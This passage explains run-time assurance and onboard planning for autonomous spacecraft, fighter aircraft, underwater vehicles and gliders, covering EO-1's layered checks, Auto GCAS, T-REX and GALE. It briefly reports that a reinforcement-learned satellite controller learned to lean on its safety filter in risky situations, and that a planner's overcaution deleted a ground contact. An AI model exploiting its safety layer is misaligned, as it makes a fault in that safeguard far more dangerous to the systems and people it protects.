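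EO-1's engineers and operators, who had three years of experience with the satellite, reviewed the models. Specialists in power, guidance and other subsystems then studied the commands ASE could issue and listed how these might harm the satellite. For each hazard, the team considered a safeguard at each of the four levels in the table and built every one that took reasonable effort.

A program generated some of SCL's checks from CASPER's model. This kept the two layers consistent but copied any mistake in the model into the checks. In one example from Cichy and colleagues, the comments require an open instrument cover, while both CASPER's rule and the generated check require a closed one. The discrepancy may only be a misprint, but comparing the two layers would not reveal it.

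To catch mistakes shared by both models, the team used a separate safety monitor in ground tests, written by developers who had no knowledge of either model. The monitor read the actual commands and checked whether they broke any of the safety limits. Each software version also had to run without an identified failure for a simulated year on workstations, a month on computers with the flight operating system, and a week on copies of the flight computer.

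### Handing over control in stages

The team gave ASE control of EO-1 step by step:

| Date | New step in flight |
|---|---|
| March 2003 | Analyzes images for clouds |
| May 2003 | Sends commands through the software bridge |
| July 2003 | Carries out plans made on the ground |
| October 2003 | Plans a calibration and a downlink on board |
| January 2004 | Plans and takes a photograph |
| March 2004 | Chooses a follow-up target from its own image analysis |
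| November 2004 | Becomes the main operations system |

When the team tested whether ASE could recognize and delete cloudy images, they replaced the delete command with a dummy. According to JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report*, this let the team receive each image and check ASE's decision. ASE also ran on the recorder's processor, so an ASE crash would not stop the main computer. Chien and colleagues acknowledge that they could take more risk because EO-1 had already completed its primary mission.

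### What went wrong in flight

JPL counts about 25 anomalies up to July 2005, four of which caused images to be lost. It describes 14 in detail and attributes six of those to software errors, five to errors in the models and three to operators. The table shows seven of them.

| Date | What happened | Cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2003 | The recorder's processor restarted while taking an image | ASE kept a critical task from running every 8 seconds | Fault protection switched the recorder off |
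| Apr 2004 | Image analysis did not run | A timing bug made a successful step look like a failure | SCL blocked one analysis and CASPER removed another |
| July 2004 | A downlink did not start | SCL expected the transmitter's "on" voltage before switching it on | SCL refused to erase the images; operators started the downlink |
| Aug 2004 | The recorder stopped before the instruments did | SCL's reading was out of date | No layer caught it; engineers found it later |
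| Jan 2005 | A ground contact disappeared from the schedule | Operators had switched the transmitter on by hand | CASPER saw a conflict and deleted the contact |
| Feb 2005 | CASPER deleted 11 images | Repairing an overlap left the satellite in an unusual state | Operators noticed the missing images and stopped ASE |
| June 2005 | The instrument covers stayed open | CASPER's repair of an overlap separated "open" from "close" | SCL closed the covers before the next turn |

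The June 2005 case is the best evidence that the layered checks work. CASPER had scheduled a turn with the covers open, which was one of the hazards on the team's list, and SCL corrected the error without help from the ground.

In July 2004, a faulty check in SCL itself caused the problem. The check had passed every test because the ground testbed had no transmitter, and its simulated voltage was always at the "on" level. But another SCL rule kept the images on the recorder until a downlink succeeded, so no data was lost.

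The August 2004 case is more worrying, because SCL had the right rule but applied it to an old reading. JPL also reports that the team removed several checks on time-critical commands because readings arrived too slowly. SCL then sent those commands with no more protection than an ordinary timed command list provides.

None of the 14 anomalies damaged the satellite. The flight software's fault protection acted in only one of the seven cases above, so those cases provide little evidence of how reliable that last layer is.

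### The general form

Engineers call the general form of this design run-time assurance. Hobbs, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, describe it as a filter between a primary controller and the machine. The primary controller can be a planner, a neural network or a human being, and nobody needs to prove that it is safe. In the simplest version, a monitor predicts where the proposed command would lead, and a switching rule picks the command that the machine receives:

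$$u_{\text{act}}=\begin{cases}u_{\text{des}} & \text{if the predicted path stays in the safe set}\\ u_{\text{b}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *u*_des is the command from the primary controller, *u*_b is the command from a trusted backup, and *u*_act is the one carried out. The safe set contains every state that meets all the written limits.

This is sound only if the backup can still reach safety at the moment of switching. Suppose a robot drives toward a wall at speed *v*, and the backup brakes with deceleration *b*. The monitor checks every *T* seconds, and between checks the primary controller may accelerate at up to *a*. The monitor can leave it in control only if the distance *d* to the wall satisfies

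$$d \ge vT+\tfrac12 aT^2+\frac{(v+aT)^2}{2b}$$

The first two terms are the distance the robot may cover before the next check. The last term is its braking distance from the speed it may have reached by then.

With *v* = 10 m/s, *b* = 5 m/s², *a* = 2 m/s² and *T* = 0.5 s, the right-hand side is 5.25 + 12.1 = 17.35 m. A rule based only on the current braking distance would not trigger braking until the robot was 10 m from the wall. If the robot were 10.5 m away at one check, it would be allowed to continue. Half a second later it could be 5.25 m away and moving at 11 m/s, and it would hit the wall at about 8 m/s even if it braked from then on.

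Even the correct formula fails if *b* is wrong. If a wet floor halves the deceleration, a monitor still using 5 m/s² could start braking as late as 12.1 m from the wall, and the robot would again hit it at about 8 m/s. Assuming a wet floor everywhere raises the threshold to 29.45 m, so the robot brakes earlier than necessary on dry floors.

Hobbs and colleagues call a spacecraft's safe mode a rudimentary form of run-time assurance. It works for a satellite that can point its solar panels at the Sun and wait, but it can fail near another spacecraft, where drifting may cause a collision. Their limits for close approaches therefore require a path that avoids the other spacecraft even if the thrusters stop working.

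### Taking control from a pilot

The primary controller of an F-16 fighter is the pilot, who can black out in hard turns or become fixated on a target and fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses GPS and a digital terrain map to predict such a crash, then takes control at the last instant and pulls up.

The blog Fighter Sweep describes a student diving at 55 degrees while the instructor called for a recovery. Auto GCAS took over at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, when the aircraft was losing roughly 900 feet of altitude per second.

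Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. For comparison, DefenceTalk quotes a figure of 34 F-16 crashes of the kind it is meant to prevent, with 24 deaths, between 1992 and 2004.

Some of the saved pilots might have recovered without help, but this is much less likely for an unconscious pilot like the one described in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016). AFRL, one of the system's developers, estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes, but this estimate is less certain than the count of saves.

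Auto GCAS also has to avoid nuisance activations, in which it takes control even though the pilot is flying safely. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so enforcing a fixed minimum height would interrupt them constantly. Waiting until the last instant reduces these interruptions but leaves little room for error in the map or the aircraft's estimated position.

### Bounding learned controllers

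Hobbs and colleagues describe another AFRL program, which trains neural networks to steer one satellite around another to inspect it. The networks learn by reinforcement learning, trying actions and receiving rewards for good results. Proving that a network always behaves safely is possible only in small, simple cases, so the team put run-time assurance beneath the networks, with up to 14 limits on distance, speed, battery charge, temperature and other quantities.

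Most of these limits use a gentler method than switching to a backup. The filter looks for the command closest to the proposed one that keeps every limit:

$$u_{\text{act}}=\arg\min_{u}\ \lVert u_{\text{des}}-u\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h_i+\alpha(h_i)\ge 0 \ \text{ for every limit } i$$

Here *h*ᵢ is the margin left before limit *i*, and *ḣ*ᵢ is how fast that margin changes under command *u*. The smaller the margin, the more slowly the function α allows it to shrink. If α(*h*) = 0.1*h* per second, a satellite 100 m outside a forbidden zone may approach it at up to 10 m/s, but at 10 m only at up to 1 m/s. Far from the limits, the network's command passes through unchanged.

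The team tested the controllers and filters on drones that imitated satellite motion. In separate tests on commercial and radiation-tolerant processors, the networks and most versions of the filter took less than 2 milliseconds per decision, which is fast enough for this task. These are laboratory results, and the team had not yet studied how well operators can supervise the system.

When the network was trained with the filter in place, it learned to rely on the filter in risky situations instead of avoiding them, unless each intervention reduced its reward. This reliance defeats part of the filter's purpose, because a fault in the filter then becomes much more dangerous.

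For satellites that schedule their own photographs, researchers call a similar filter a shield. Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub, in *Performance Evaluation of Shielded Neural Networks for Autonomous Agile Earth Observing Satellites*, simulated a satellite that must not drain its battery or let the reaction wheels that turn it spin too fast. They trained networks on episodes of three orbits, then ran them for 90 orbits. Satellites with shields earned less reward per unit of time but more in total, because they survived longer.

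The study compared several shields. A one-step shield allows an action if the next state is safe, while a two-step shield also requires a safe action to be available from that state. The satellite cannot recharge in the Earth's shadow, and at 20 watts it uses 12 watt-hours during 36 minutes of shadow. If it enters with 10 watt-hours, it still has charge, but no action can prevent the battery from running out. Looking one or two steps ahead is therefore not enough unless the definition of "safe" includes a reserve for the whole shadow.

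### Less time to check

Newer planners in orbit have to decide faster. In dynamic targeting, a satellite looks ahead along its path, analyzes the image on board and chooses where to point its instrument before it arrives. A satellite in low orbit covers about 7 km of ground per second, so a cloud 400 km ahead is less than a minute away.

*Flight of Dynamic Targeting on the CogniSAT-6 Spacecraft* (2025) reports that an identical spacecraft turned fast enough in tests, but that meeting the time limit needed significant engineering work. By July 2025, CogniSAT-6 had demonstrated dynamic targeting in orbit by avoiding clouds, according to *Real-Time Instrument Planning and Perception for Novel Measurements of Dynamic Phenomena* (2025). A NASA demonstration called Federated Autonomous Measurement is due to extend the method to volcanic plumes.

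Ground controllers learned of EO-1's decision to take a second photograph of Mount Erebus four hours before the photograph was taken, and they might have been able to cancel it. Dynamic targeting leaves no time for controllers to intervene, so every check has to run on board.

### Missing limits and excessive caution

A monitor can only enforce limits that someone has written down, such as a maximum temperature or the safety polygons that keep underwater gliders within an area. When ASE crowded out a critical task in November 2003, no rule in the planner or executive covered that kind of harm. Designers try to address this by searching for hazards systematically, as the EO-1 team did with its subsystem specialists. This finds many hazards, but nobody can show that it finds all of them.

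The monitor also depends on its sensors. In February 2005, SCL repeated a command to close an instrument cover that was already closed, because a busy processor had delayed the reading. Tran and colleagues recommend comparing two independent readings before declaring a failure. That helps with a faulty sensor, but both readings can be late if they pass through the same overloaded processor.

Limits can also conflict. A satellite may have to point its antenna at a ground station even though this would turn a sensitive camera toward the Sun. If no command meets every limit, the filter's calculation has no solution. *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* (McQuinn, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter that can break less important limits at a very high penalty, while at least one limit stays absolute. Engineers must therefore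 decide in advance which limits the satellite may break first.

Excessive caution stops useful work, as when CASPER deleted the ground contact in January 2005. The EO-1 team accepted some lost work because Cichy and colleagues considered a missed image tolerable but a risk to the satellite unacceptable. After the lost contact, the team removed the rule that had caused the conflict, judging that this posed no risk to the satellite. That was reasonable for a transmitter switch, but removing a rule because it causes false alarms is dangerous if the rule also prevents a rare accident.

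## Underwater vehicles that plan their own tasks

An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) that stops may drift away and be unable to report that anything is wrong, whereas a satellite in safe mode can usually wait for instructions from the ground. *Toward Extraplanetary Under-Ice Exploration*, by Kunz, Murphy and colleagues, describes the limits AUVs face, based on a 2007 expedition in which two of them searched for hot springs on the floor of the Arctic Ocean. A typical radio modem reaches only a few centimeters through seawater, and GPS does not work below the surface. Sound travels for kilometers, but at the expedition's working range it carried at most about 80 bits per second, so a 1-megabyte photograph would take 28 hours to send. The batteries lasted about 24 hours, and descent and ascent alone could use half of their energy.

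People on the ship can therefore send a short command, but they learn too little about the vehicle's surroundings to steer it. Most AUVs follow a script that operators write before the dive. A script works well for mapping a fixed area, but not when the feature being measured has moved or a current has slowed the vehicle.

### T-REX: several planners with different horizons

The Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute (MBARI) built T-REX, the Teleo-Reactive Executive, so that underwater vehicles could plan on board. *Adaptive Control for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (McGann, Py and colleagues, 2008) explains that the ocean can change so fast that if a single planner worked out a whole mission in full detail, the plan could be out of date before it was finished. T-REX therefore divides the work among several control loops, called reactors. Each reactor manages its own facts and has its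 own horizon (how far ahead it plans) and latency (how long it may take to plan).

| Reactor | Horizon | Latency | Typical output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission manager | Whole mission, for example 10 hours | Up to minutes | Go to the survey area by a certain time |
| Navigator | About 60 seconds | 1 second | Descend; get a GPS fix |
| Vehicle control | None | None | Movements of the vehicle; reports of its state |

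The first two reactors plan on timelines, as the Remote Agent did. Each timeline has one owner, the only reactor that can decide what goes on it. The others can read it or request a goal on it. A shared clock ticks once a second, and at each tick T-REX goes through four steps:

1. Each reactor publishes any new values on the timelines it owns. Where nothing new arrives, the other reactors assume that the old value still holds.
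2. Each reactor fits these observations into its plan. If the navigator expects the vehicle to be within 0.3 m of the surface for a GPS fix but the depth is 1 m, the observation replaces the expectation, and the navigator may have to discard its plan.
3. Each reactor passes on the goals that are due.
4. The rest of the second goes to planning. The planner works in small steps that each leave the plan consistent, so it can pause at the next tick and continue afterwards.

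A goal is due when its possible start time falls inside a window. If τ is the current time, and λ and π are the latency and horizon of the reactor that will receive the goal, the window is

$$[\tau+\lambda,\ \tau+\lambda+\pi]$$

With a latency of 1 second and a horizon of 60 seconds, the navigator receives a goal between 61 seconds and 1 second before the goal can start. This window gives the navigator time to plan and keeps the mission manager from committing too early to steps that it might still have to change.

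All the reactors share one domain model. McGann and colleagues contrast this with the Remote Agent, whose parts had separate models and were hard to integrate. A shared model prevents mismatches between layers, but a mistake in it reaches every layer. Earth Observing-1 had a safeguard that a shared model removes, because its executive had a separate rule about the instrument covers and closed them when the planner had left them open.

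### T-REX at sea

The team tested T-REX in and around Monterey Bay on a Dorado AUV, which travels at 1.5 m/s. In one survey, the AUV looked for sheets of suspended particles that spread out from the seafloor, and in another, for a plume of water flowing out of an estuary. It had to sample the water inside these features, whose positions nobody knew in advance.

To estimate whether the vehicle was inside, T-REX used a hidden Markov model, which updates the probability of a state that no sensor measures directly:

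$$p(s_t)=a_t\,p(c_t\mid s_t)\sum_{s'}p(s_t\mid s')\,p(s'_{t-1})$$

The state *s* is either "in" or "out", *c* is the category of the latest sensor reading, and *a* scales the two results so they add up to 1. Suppose the probability of "in" was 0.2 after the previous reading, each state lasts until the next reading with probability 0.9, and a cloudy reading has probability 0.8 inside the feature and 0.1 outside. The probability of being inside just before the new reading is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. One cloudy reading raises it to 0.208 / (0.208 + 0.074), or about 0.74. Once "in" was likely enough and the last sample was far enough away, a rule in the domain model called for a new sample, and the planner chose a canister and scheduled the command.

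During the four-hour particle survey, T-REX issued 188 commands that an operator would otherwise have had to script. It took no samples outside the target in either survey. T-REX kept 28 timelines up to date on a 367 MHz processor. The processor load peaked at 25%, and planning used less than 1% on average. When the vehicle had to replan, only the navigator's short plan changed. These results show the design works on a small computer, but two surveys are too few to estimate how often it fails.

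According to Rajan, one of its developers, T-REX was an operational, open-source system by about 2010 and had also tracked ocean fronts and drifting buoys, but was "non-trivial to use". Off Portugal in July 2013, a team found that operators had trouble following what a fully autonomous underwater vehicle was doing. The team therefore had a person choose which buoy to follow and which tasks to send to the onboard planner, as Faria, Pinto and colleagues explain in *Coordinating UAVs and AUVs for Oceanographic Field Experiments*. The team was still working on guarantees that the planner would not cause unsafe behavior.

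In the Azores in 2015, Ferreira, Costa and colleagues used a planner on the ship to assign tasks to aircraft and AUVs under human supervision, and deliberately left some constraints out of its model (*Advancing Multi-Vehicle Deployments in Oceanographic Field Experiments*, 2018). Thierauf reports that nobody maintains T-REX any more, and blames its specialized modeling language, which few people outside a small group of operators could use (*Deployment and Development of a Cognitive Teleoreactive Framework for Deep Sea Autonomy*, 2025).

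### Planning an inspection tour

Underwater installations such as oil and gas equipment need regular inspection. Cashmore, Fox and colleagues (2014), in *AUV mission control via temporal planning*, worked on plans for a single inspection tour by an AUV. Temporal planning suits this job because each inspection takes time and energy, and some may have deadlines. In PDDL 2.1, a version of the planning language that includes durations, an inspection could look like this:

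```
(:durative-action inspect
  :parameters (?v - vehicle ?p - point)
  :duration   (= ?duration (time-needed ?p))
  :condition  (and (over all (at ?v ?p))
                   (at start (>= (battery ?v) (energy-needed ?p))))
  :effect     (and (at start (decrease (battery ?v) (energy-needed ?p)))
                   (at end (inspected ?p))))
```

The vehicle must stay at the point throughout the inspection and have enough energy at the start. The point counts as inspected only when the inspection ends. The planner picks the order and the start times, but the engineers supply the values of `time-needed` and `energy-needed`.

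Those values are uncertain, so a careful engineer sets them high. Many tasks then finish early, leaving the vehicle spare time. Cashmore, Fox, Derek Long, Daniele Magazzeni and Bram Ridder developed opportunistic planning, which lets AUVs use this time for extra tasks. The planner looks for a short additional plan that starts at the vehicle's current position and ends where the main plan can resume.

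Suppose an inspection takes 18 minutes instead of the planned 30, which leaves 12 minutes to spare. A nearby valve takes 3 minutes to reach, 4 to inspect and 3 to return from, so the 10-minute detour fits if the vehicle also has enough energy. However, the spare time was there to protect the main mission from delays. If the vehicle uses it for an extra task, a later delay is more likely to make it miss a deadline.

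Tosello, Cimatti and colleagues (2024), in *Opportunistic (Re)planning for Long-Term Deep-Ocean Inspection*, describe a planner that adapts to problems and new inspection points during long missions. They report its deployment on an oil and gas field in Norway. Tasks that involve touching equipment are harder. Palomeras (2016) reports that the Girona 500 AUV turned valves on a panel in a water tank and coped with several errors, including some the researchers caused on purpose.

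### A valid plan that strands the vehicle

Suppose an AUV's battery holds 10 units of energy. According to the domain model, inspecting points A, B and C uses 4, 5 and 3 units, and returning uses 2. The battery does not hold enough energy for all three inspections, so the planner searches for the best pair.

| Inspections | Modeled use, including return | Use if everything costs 10% more | Result at sea |
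|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 11 | 12.1 | Planner rejects this plan |
| B and C | 10 | 11 | Battery runs out before the vehicle is back |
| A and C | 9 | 9.9 | Vehicle returns |

A planner that only counts inspections rates the last two plans equally. If the planner also weighs importance and B matters more than A, it chooses the plan with B and C, which strands the vehicle. The plan with A and C is better but still has little margin, since it fails if real use exceeds the model's value by more than 11%. If real use followed a normal distribution around the model's value with a standard deviation of 10%, the plan with B and C would fail half the time and the plan with A and C about 13% of the time.

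An overrun of 10% is not unusual. At the Dorado's speed of 1.5 m/s, an opposing current of only 0.14 m/s lengthens a trip by about 10% and raises energy use roughly in proportion. Tsiogkas, De Carolis and Lane point out in *Towards an online heuristic method for energy-constrained underwater sensing mission planning* that commercial planning software usually estimates only how long a mission will take.

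Replanning helps if the vehicle detects the overrun early enough. If every action uses 10% more energy than predicted, the battery holds 4.5 units after the inspection of B, but by the model's estimate, inspecting C and returning takes 5. The executive can detect the shortfall and send the vehicle home. But if a current slows the vehicle only on the way back, the battery holds the predicted 2 units after the second inspection and the return takes 2.2, so it is too late for a new plan to save the vehicle. The plan therefore needs an energy reserve for the part of the trip still ahead.

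A plan validator would not catch this problem. VAL, which Richard Howey, Derek Long and Maria Fox developed for PDDL, reads the domain model, the problem and the plan. It steps through the plan in time order, checking each action's conditions and applying its effects, then checks the goal. For B, C and return, it would calculate a battery level of 5, then 2, then 0, and accept the plan.

VAL proves that a plan fits the model without relying on the planner's search, which is useful because planners are complicated programs with bugs. It cannot prove that the model matches real conditions at sea, because it takes `energy-needed` from the same file as the planner. Only measurements can test that number. If the logs of earlier dives show that returning has used up to 2.4 units, engineers can put 2.4 in the model. The plan with B and C then needs 10.4 units, and both the planner and VAL will reject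 it.

### Testing several plans in a simulator

A more detailed model would also reduce the gap, but it would slow the search. *Risk-Averse Planning and Plan Assessment for Marine Robots* (Mohammadi Kashani, John and colleagues, 2024) keeps the planner's model simple and tests several of its plans in a detailed simulator before choosing one. In the paper's scenario, an AUV has to inspect underwater tanks, and one shortcut leads through a narrow passage where it could collide with a tank.

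To get different plans, they vary how strongly the planner avoids risk. The planner minimizes the average penalty (1/γ)^*c*, where *c* is the plan's cost and γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, each extra unit of cost doubles the penalty. A route that always costs 4 has a penalty of 16. A route that costs either 1 or 6, with equal chance, has an average penalty of (2 + 64)/2 = 33, although its average cost is only 3.5. The planner therefore chooses the predictable route. With γ close to 1, it would choose the route with the lower average cost.

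A second program turns each plan into a detailed path, and the simulator runs it 10 times with small random changes to the position of one tank.

| Plan | Path length (m) | Mean time (s) | Variance (s²) | Standard deviation (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 25.23 | 293 | 1.92 | 1.4 |
| P2 | 47.48 | 297 | 1.80 | 1.3 |
| P3 | 63.73 | 322 | 0.17 | 0.4 |
| P4 | 34.19 | 294 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| P5 | 57.73 | 305 | 0.10 | 0.3 |

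Mohammadi Kashani and colleagues prefer path P4 because it takes only one second longer than P1 on average and its time varies much less. The simulator was useful because the similar times could not be inferred from path length, as P4 is 36% longer than P1. The practical gain is small, though, because even P1's time typically varies by less than 2 seconds in nearly 5 minutes.

The variation in time is also a poor guide to the risk of rare accidents. If a plan led to a collision once in 100 runs on average, 10 runs would have only about a 10% chance of including one. The simulator is also a model, and only the tank's position varied in this experiment. More runs would give a better estimate of the risk in the simulator, but they would not show whether its currents and sonar errors match the real ones.

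### DINOS-R on the vehicle Sentry

Sentry, an AUV of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, has made more than 700 dives with software that follows a prepared list of commands. On dive 768, in March 2025, the team tested a possible replacement called DINOS-R. According to Thierauf, they gave it a goal with two conditions, `did_survey(zone_a)` and `at_depth(surface)`. DINOS-R worked out from its model of Sentry's abilities that the vehicle had to descend, calibrate its magnetometer, survey the area along parallel lines and come back up. It also calculated the survey lines.

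Before the dive, the team replaced the calculated lines with a path from an earlier dive for safety, and removed the calibration, which this test did not need. The dive showed that DINOS-R could carry out a mission at sea, but it did not test the calculated lines.

Sentry completed the survey but had problems with coordinate frames, the reference systems that define positions, because the developers had rewritten some of its basic functions. Thierauf treats these problems as implementation issues that do not affect the design. They still matter for safety, because a vehicle using the wrong coordinate frame can follow a correct plan into a forbidden area.

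Thirty minutes before the expected end of the survey, the operators sent a new goal by sound, which was to be ready for recovery. DINOS-R made a new plan in which Sentry dropped its weights, turned its thrusters and waited for the ship. Sending a goal instead of a list of commands helps because the acoustic link carries so few bits per second.

DINOS-R can also detect some errors in its own model. When a "go to" action succeeds, it infers that the vehicle has arrived and can check this against the position from the navigation sensors. A mismatch means that the model, the sensors or the vehicle has a fault. The software also monitors limits such as maximum depth and can interrupt the mission to protect the vehicle.

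Stronger safeguards were still in development in 2025, including rules such as always finishing with more than a set percentage of battery, and links to the model checkers SPIN and PRISM. PRISM calculates probabilities, so it could estimate the chance that a plan drains the battery, although the estimate would depend on the probabilities engineers put into the model.

### Lost vehicles and estimates of risk

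An AUV in trouble in open water can usually float to the surface and wait for a ship, but under ice it cannot. On February 16, 2005, the British AUV Autosub2 disappeared beneath 250 m of ice, about 15 km from the edge of the Fimbulisen ice shelf in Antarctica, according to Griffiths and Trembanis (2007). Fazackerley writes in *'The ice pack may shut the door in our face'* (2005) that the £1.5 million vehicle had tried to float up after running into trouble.

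The inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 blamed a technical failure in the vehicle rather than its mission plan. But the board could not identify the actual cause because nobody could recover the wreck (Strutt, 2006, *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*). Records of lost AUVs generally have this problem, since the evidence often disappears with the vehicle. In 2024, the University of Gothenburg lost its AUV Ran under an Antarctic ice shelf on its second expedition to the Thwaites Glacier area (The Maritime Executive, *University of Gothenburg AUV Goes Missing Under Antarctic Ice Shelf*).

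The Autosub2 inquiry recommended a reliability analysis before each future campaign. Autosub3 was due to dive near Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica in January 2009, but engineers had too few vehicle losses to calculate a loss rate, so they used faults instead. *Results of Expert Judgments* (Griffiths, 2009) describes a model based on 67 faults from earlier Autosub3 missions. Experts judged how serious each fault would be in open water, near the coast, under sea ice and under an ice shelf.

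In simplified form, if fault *i* occurs on a fraction *f*ᵢ of missions and leads to a loss with probability *p*ᵢ, the chance that the vehicle survives a mission is

$$S=\prod_i (1-f_i\,p_i)$$

Suppose a vehicle has ten possible faults, each of which occurs on one mission in 20. If each fault has a 1% chance of causing a loss in open water, the risk of losing the vehicle is about 0.5% per mission. If the chance is 30% under an ice shelf, the risk is about 14%. The faults are equally frequent in both places, but the crew has far fewer ways to recover the vehicle under ice.

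The values of *p*ᵢ are expert opinions, which can differ widely. The method also works less well for a new planner, because the planner may send the vehicle into situations that do not appear in the vehicle's fault history. Engineers would have to add new kinds of fault, such as a plan that leaves too little energy for the return, and would have no past missions from which to estimate how often these faults occur. This lack of data would also weaken a safety case for the planner.

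No published loss record seems to compare adaptive missions with scripted ones, so it is unknown whether onboard planning raises the risk of losing a vehicle. Planning could lower the risk by turning the vehicle back when its energy runs low, or raise it by choosing routes that nobody has reviewed.

Many operators have worried about the second possibility. In October 2012, 25 developers and users of AUVs answered a survey about why adaptive planning had not spread, and 14 named uncertainty about the vehicle's behavior as the most likely reason. In a more detailed breakdown of the reasons, a lack of demonstrations at sea ranked first, ahead of a lack of benefits. One participant thought that adaptive planning would bring little benefit on at least 75% of dives, because these followed standard mapping patterns. Adoption still seems limited, and Darvariu and colleagues wrote in 2026 that fully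 autonomous long-term operation of underwater gliders "remains rare in practice".

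## Steering underwater gliders through uncertain currents

One exception is GALE, the Glider Autonomy Long-term Planning Engine, which the University of Oxford and the UK's National Oceanography Centre (NOC) developed. In 2025 it piloted gliders in the North Sea, choosing a new direction each time one surfaced.

A glider changes its volume to sink or rise, and its wings turn part of this vertical motion into forward motion. One dive consists of several descents and climbs in a sawtooth pattern. Moving this way uses so little energy that a glider can work for months. However, it travels at only about 1 km/h, according to Oxford Robotics Institute's *Autonomous piloting of gliders for ocean monitoring*, so currents strongly affect its path.

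Pilots on shore usually set a distant waypoint, and the glider heads straight for it after every surfacing, which Darvariu and colleagues call "straight-to-goal" steering. The pilots can adjust the waypoint each time the glider surfaces, but it surfaces day and night, and nobody can attend to every surfacing. Even so, manual piloting makes up about 18% of a campaign's cost.

### Correcting for a current

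Suppose a glider moves at 0.3 m/s through the water and dives for four hours. In still water it would cover 4.3 km. A steady cross-current of 0.2 m/s pushes it 2.9 km sideways, unless it aims into the current at an angle whose sine is 0.2/0.3, or about 42 degrees. If the tide reverses halfway through the dive, the two halves of the drift cancel, and a glider that holds this correction throughout will miss its target.

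| Steering | Steady current | Current reverses halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 4.3 km forward, 2.9 km sideways | 4.3 km forward, no sideways error |
| 42 degrees into the initial current | 3.2 km forward, no sideways error | 3.2 km forward, 2.9 km sideways |

The same applies over several dives. If the current reverses between the first dive and the second, a glider that holds its course ends up back on its line, 8.6 km ahead, while one that corrects fully during each dive advances only 6.4 km. A planner therefore has to account for currents beyond the next surfacing, using forecasts that may be wrong.

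### The problem as a Markov decision process

GALE treats each dive as one decision in an MDP:

| Part of the MDP | In GALE |
|---|---|
| State | The glider's position and the time when it surfaces |
| Action | A dive direction relative to the goal, such as 20 degrees to the left |
| Outcome | An uncertain position and time of the next surfacing |
| Cost | The duration of the dive |
| Goal | Any position within 1 or 2 km of a target point |

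The state includes the time because the same place can have opposite currents six hours apart. Directions are measured relative to the goal, so the planner needs to choose among only a few. In one campaign, GALE had five options, from 40 degrees left of the goal to 40 degrees right, because the noise in a glider's motion would mask the effect of any finer adjustment.

The planner searches for the direction with the lowest expected time to the goal. It scores routes only on time, so a route beside a shipping lane scores the same as an equally fast one through empty water.

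### Monte Carlo tree search

Position and time can take any value, so GALE cannot store the best action for every state. It searches outward from the latest surfacing instead, using Monte Carlo tree search. The tree alternates between directions the glider could take and places where it might then surface. Xiao, Darvariu and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Process Aggregation for Root-Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search with Continuous Actions*, list four steps, which the search repeats until its budget runs out:

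1. **Selection.** Start at the glider's current state and follow promising directions down the tree.
2. **Expansion.** Add a new direction, or a new surfacing point from the simulator.
3. **Simulation.** Estimate how long the rest of the trip would take from there.
4. **Backpropagation.** Add this estimate to the dive times along the path, and update the average for every direction on it.

Many programs carry out the third step by simulating further moves to the end. GALE's simulator is too slow for that, so GALE estimates the remaining travel time by dividing the remaining distance by the glider's speed and multiplying by 1.77. It uses this factor because tracks in preliminary deployments were typically 1.77 times as long as a straight line. For a glider 10 km from its goal and moving at 0.3 m/s, the estimate is 9.3 hours × 1.77, or about 16 hours.

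Selection has to balance directions that have done well against those with few trials. GALE uses a rule called UCT (Upper Confidence Bounds for Trees). Written for costs, it picks the direction *a* with the lowest score:

$$\text{score}_a = T_a - C\,\sqrt{2\ln N \,/\, n_a}$$

*T*ₐ is the average time to the goal in the trials of direction *a* so far, *n*ₐ is the number of those trials, and *N* is the number of trials of all directions from the same point in the tree. The constant C sets how strongly the rule favors directions with few trials. With C = 5 hours, the scores after 100 trials might look like this:

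| Direction | Trials | Average time to goal (hours) | Score (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to goal | 60 | 20.0 | 18.0 |
| 30 degrees left | 30 | 19.5 | 16.7 |
| 30 degrees right | 10 | 21.0 | 16.2 |

The search tries the right next, which has the worst average but the fewest trials. If the right keeps doing badly, its score soon rises above the others and the search tries them instead.

Continuous outcomes cause another difficulty. The simulator practically never produces the same surfacing point twice, so each trial would open a new branch and the tree would never get past the first dive, as Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces*, explain. The remedy, progressive widening, limits the number of surfacing points below a direction to

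$$k\,n_a^{\alpha}$$

where *n*ₐ is again the number of trials of that direction, and k and α are constants. With k = 1 and α = 0.5, a direction with 100 trials has about 10 surfacing points. Once it reaches the limit, the search returns to an existing point instead of simulating a new one, and can explore the dives that follow. The price is that a few unrepresentative early points can distort the average.

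GALE also limits how many directions it tries from each point, always starting with the one straight to the goal. This double progressive widening keeps the search tree narrow enough to reach several dives ahead.

GALE builds eight trees in parallel, with 5,000 or 10,000 trials each, while the glider is at the surface. Each tree has a different random seed, so each assumes a different forecast error. GALE takes the best direction from each tree and uses the most common one. The vote works because there are only a few directions to choose from. If GALE could choose any angle, each tree would probably return a slightly different one. Xiao and colleagues address this problem by estimating the value of angles that no tree has tried.

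### Simulating a dive

A detailed simulator for this type of glider already existed, but it ran too slowly for thousands of trials and did not account for errors in the forecast. The Oxford team wrote a simpler one:

1. It calculates the glider's speed from its control settings and the properties of the water, then adds random errors to its speed and direction.
2. It looks up the forecast current at the glider's position and depth. The forecast divides the sea into cells 1.5 km wide, with 33 depth levels and a new set of values for each hour.
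3. It changes the strength and direction of the current by a random error that stays the same throughout the simulation, as if the whole forecast were biased.
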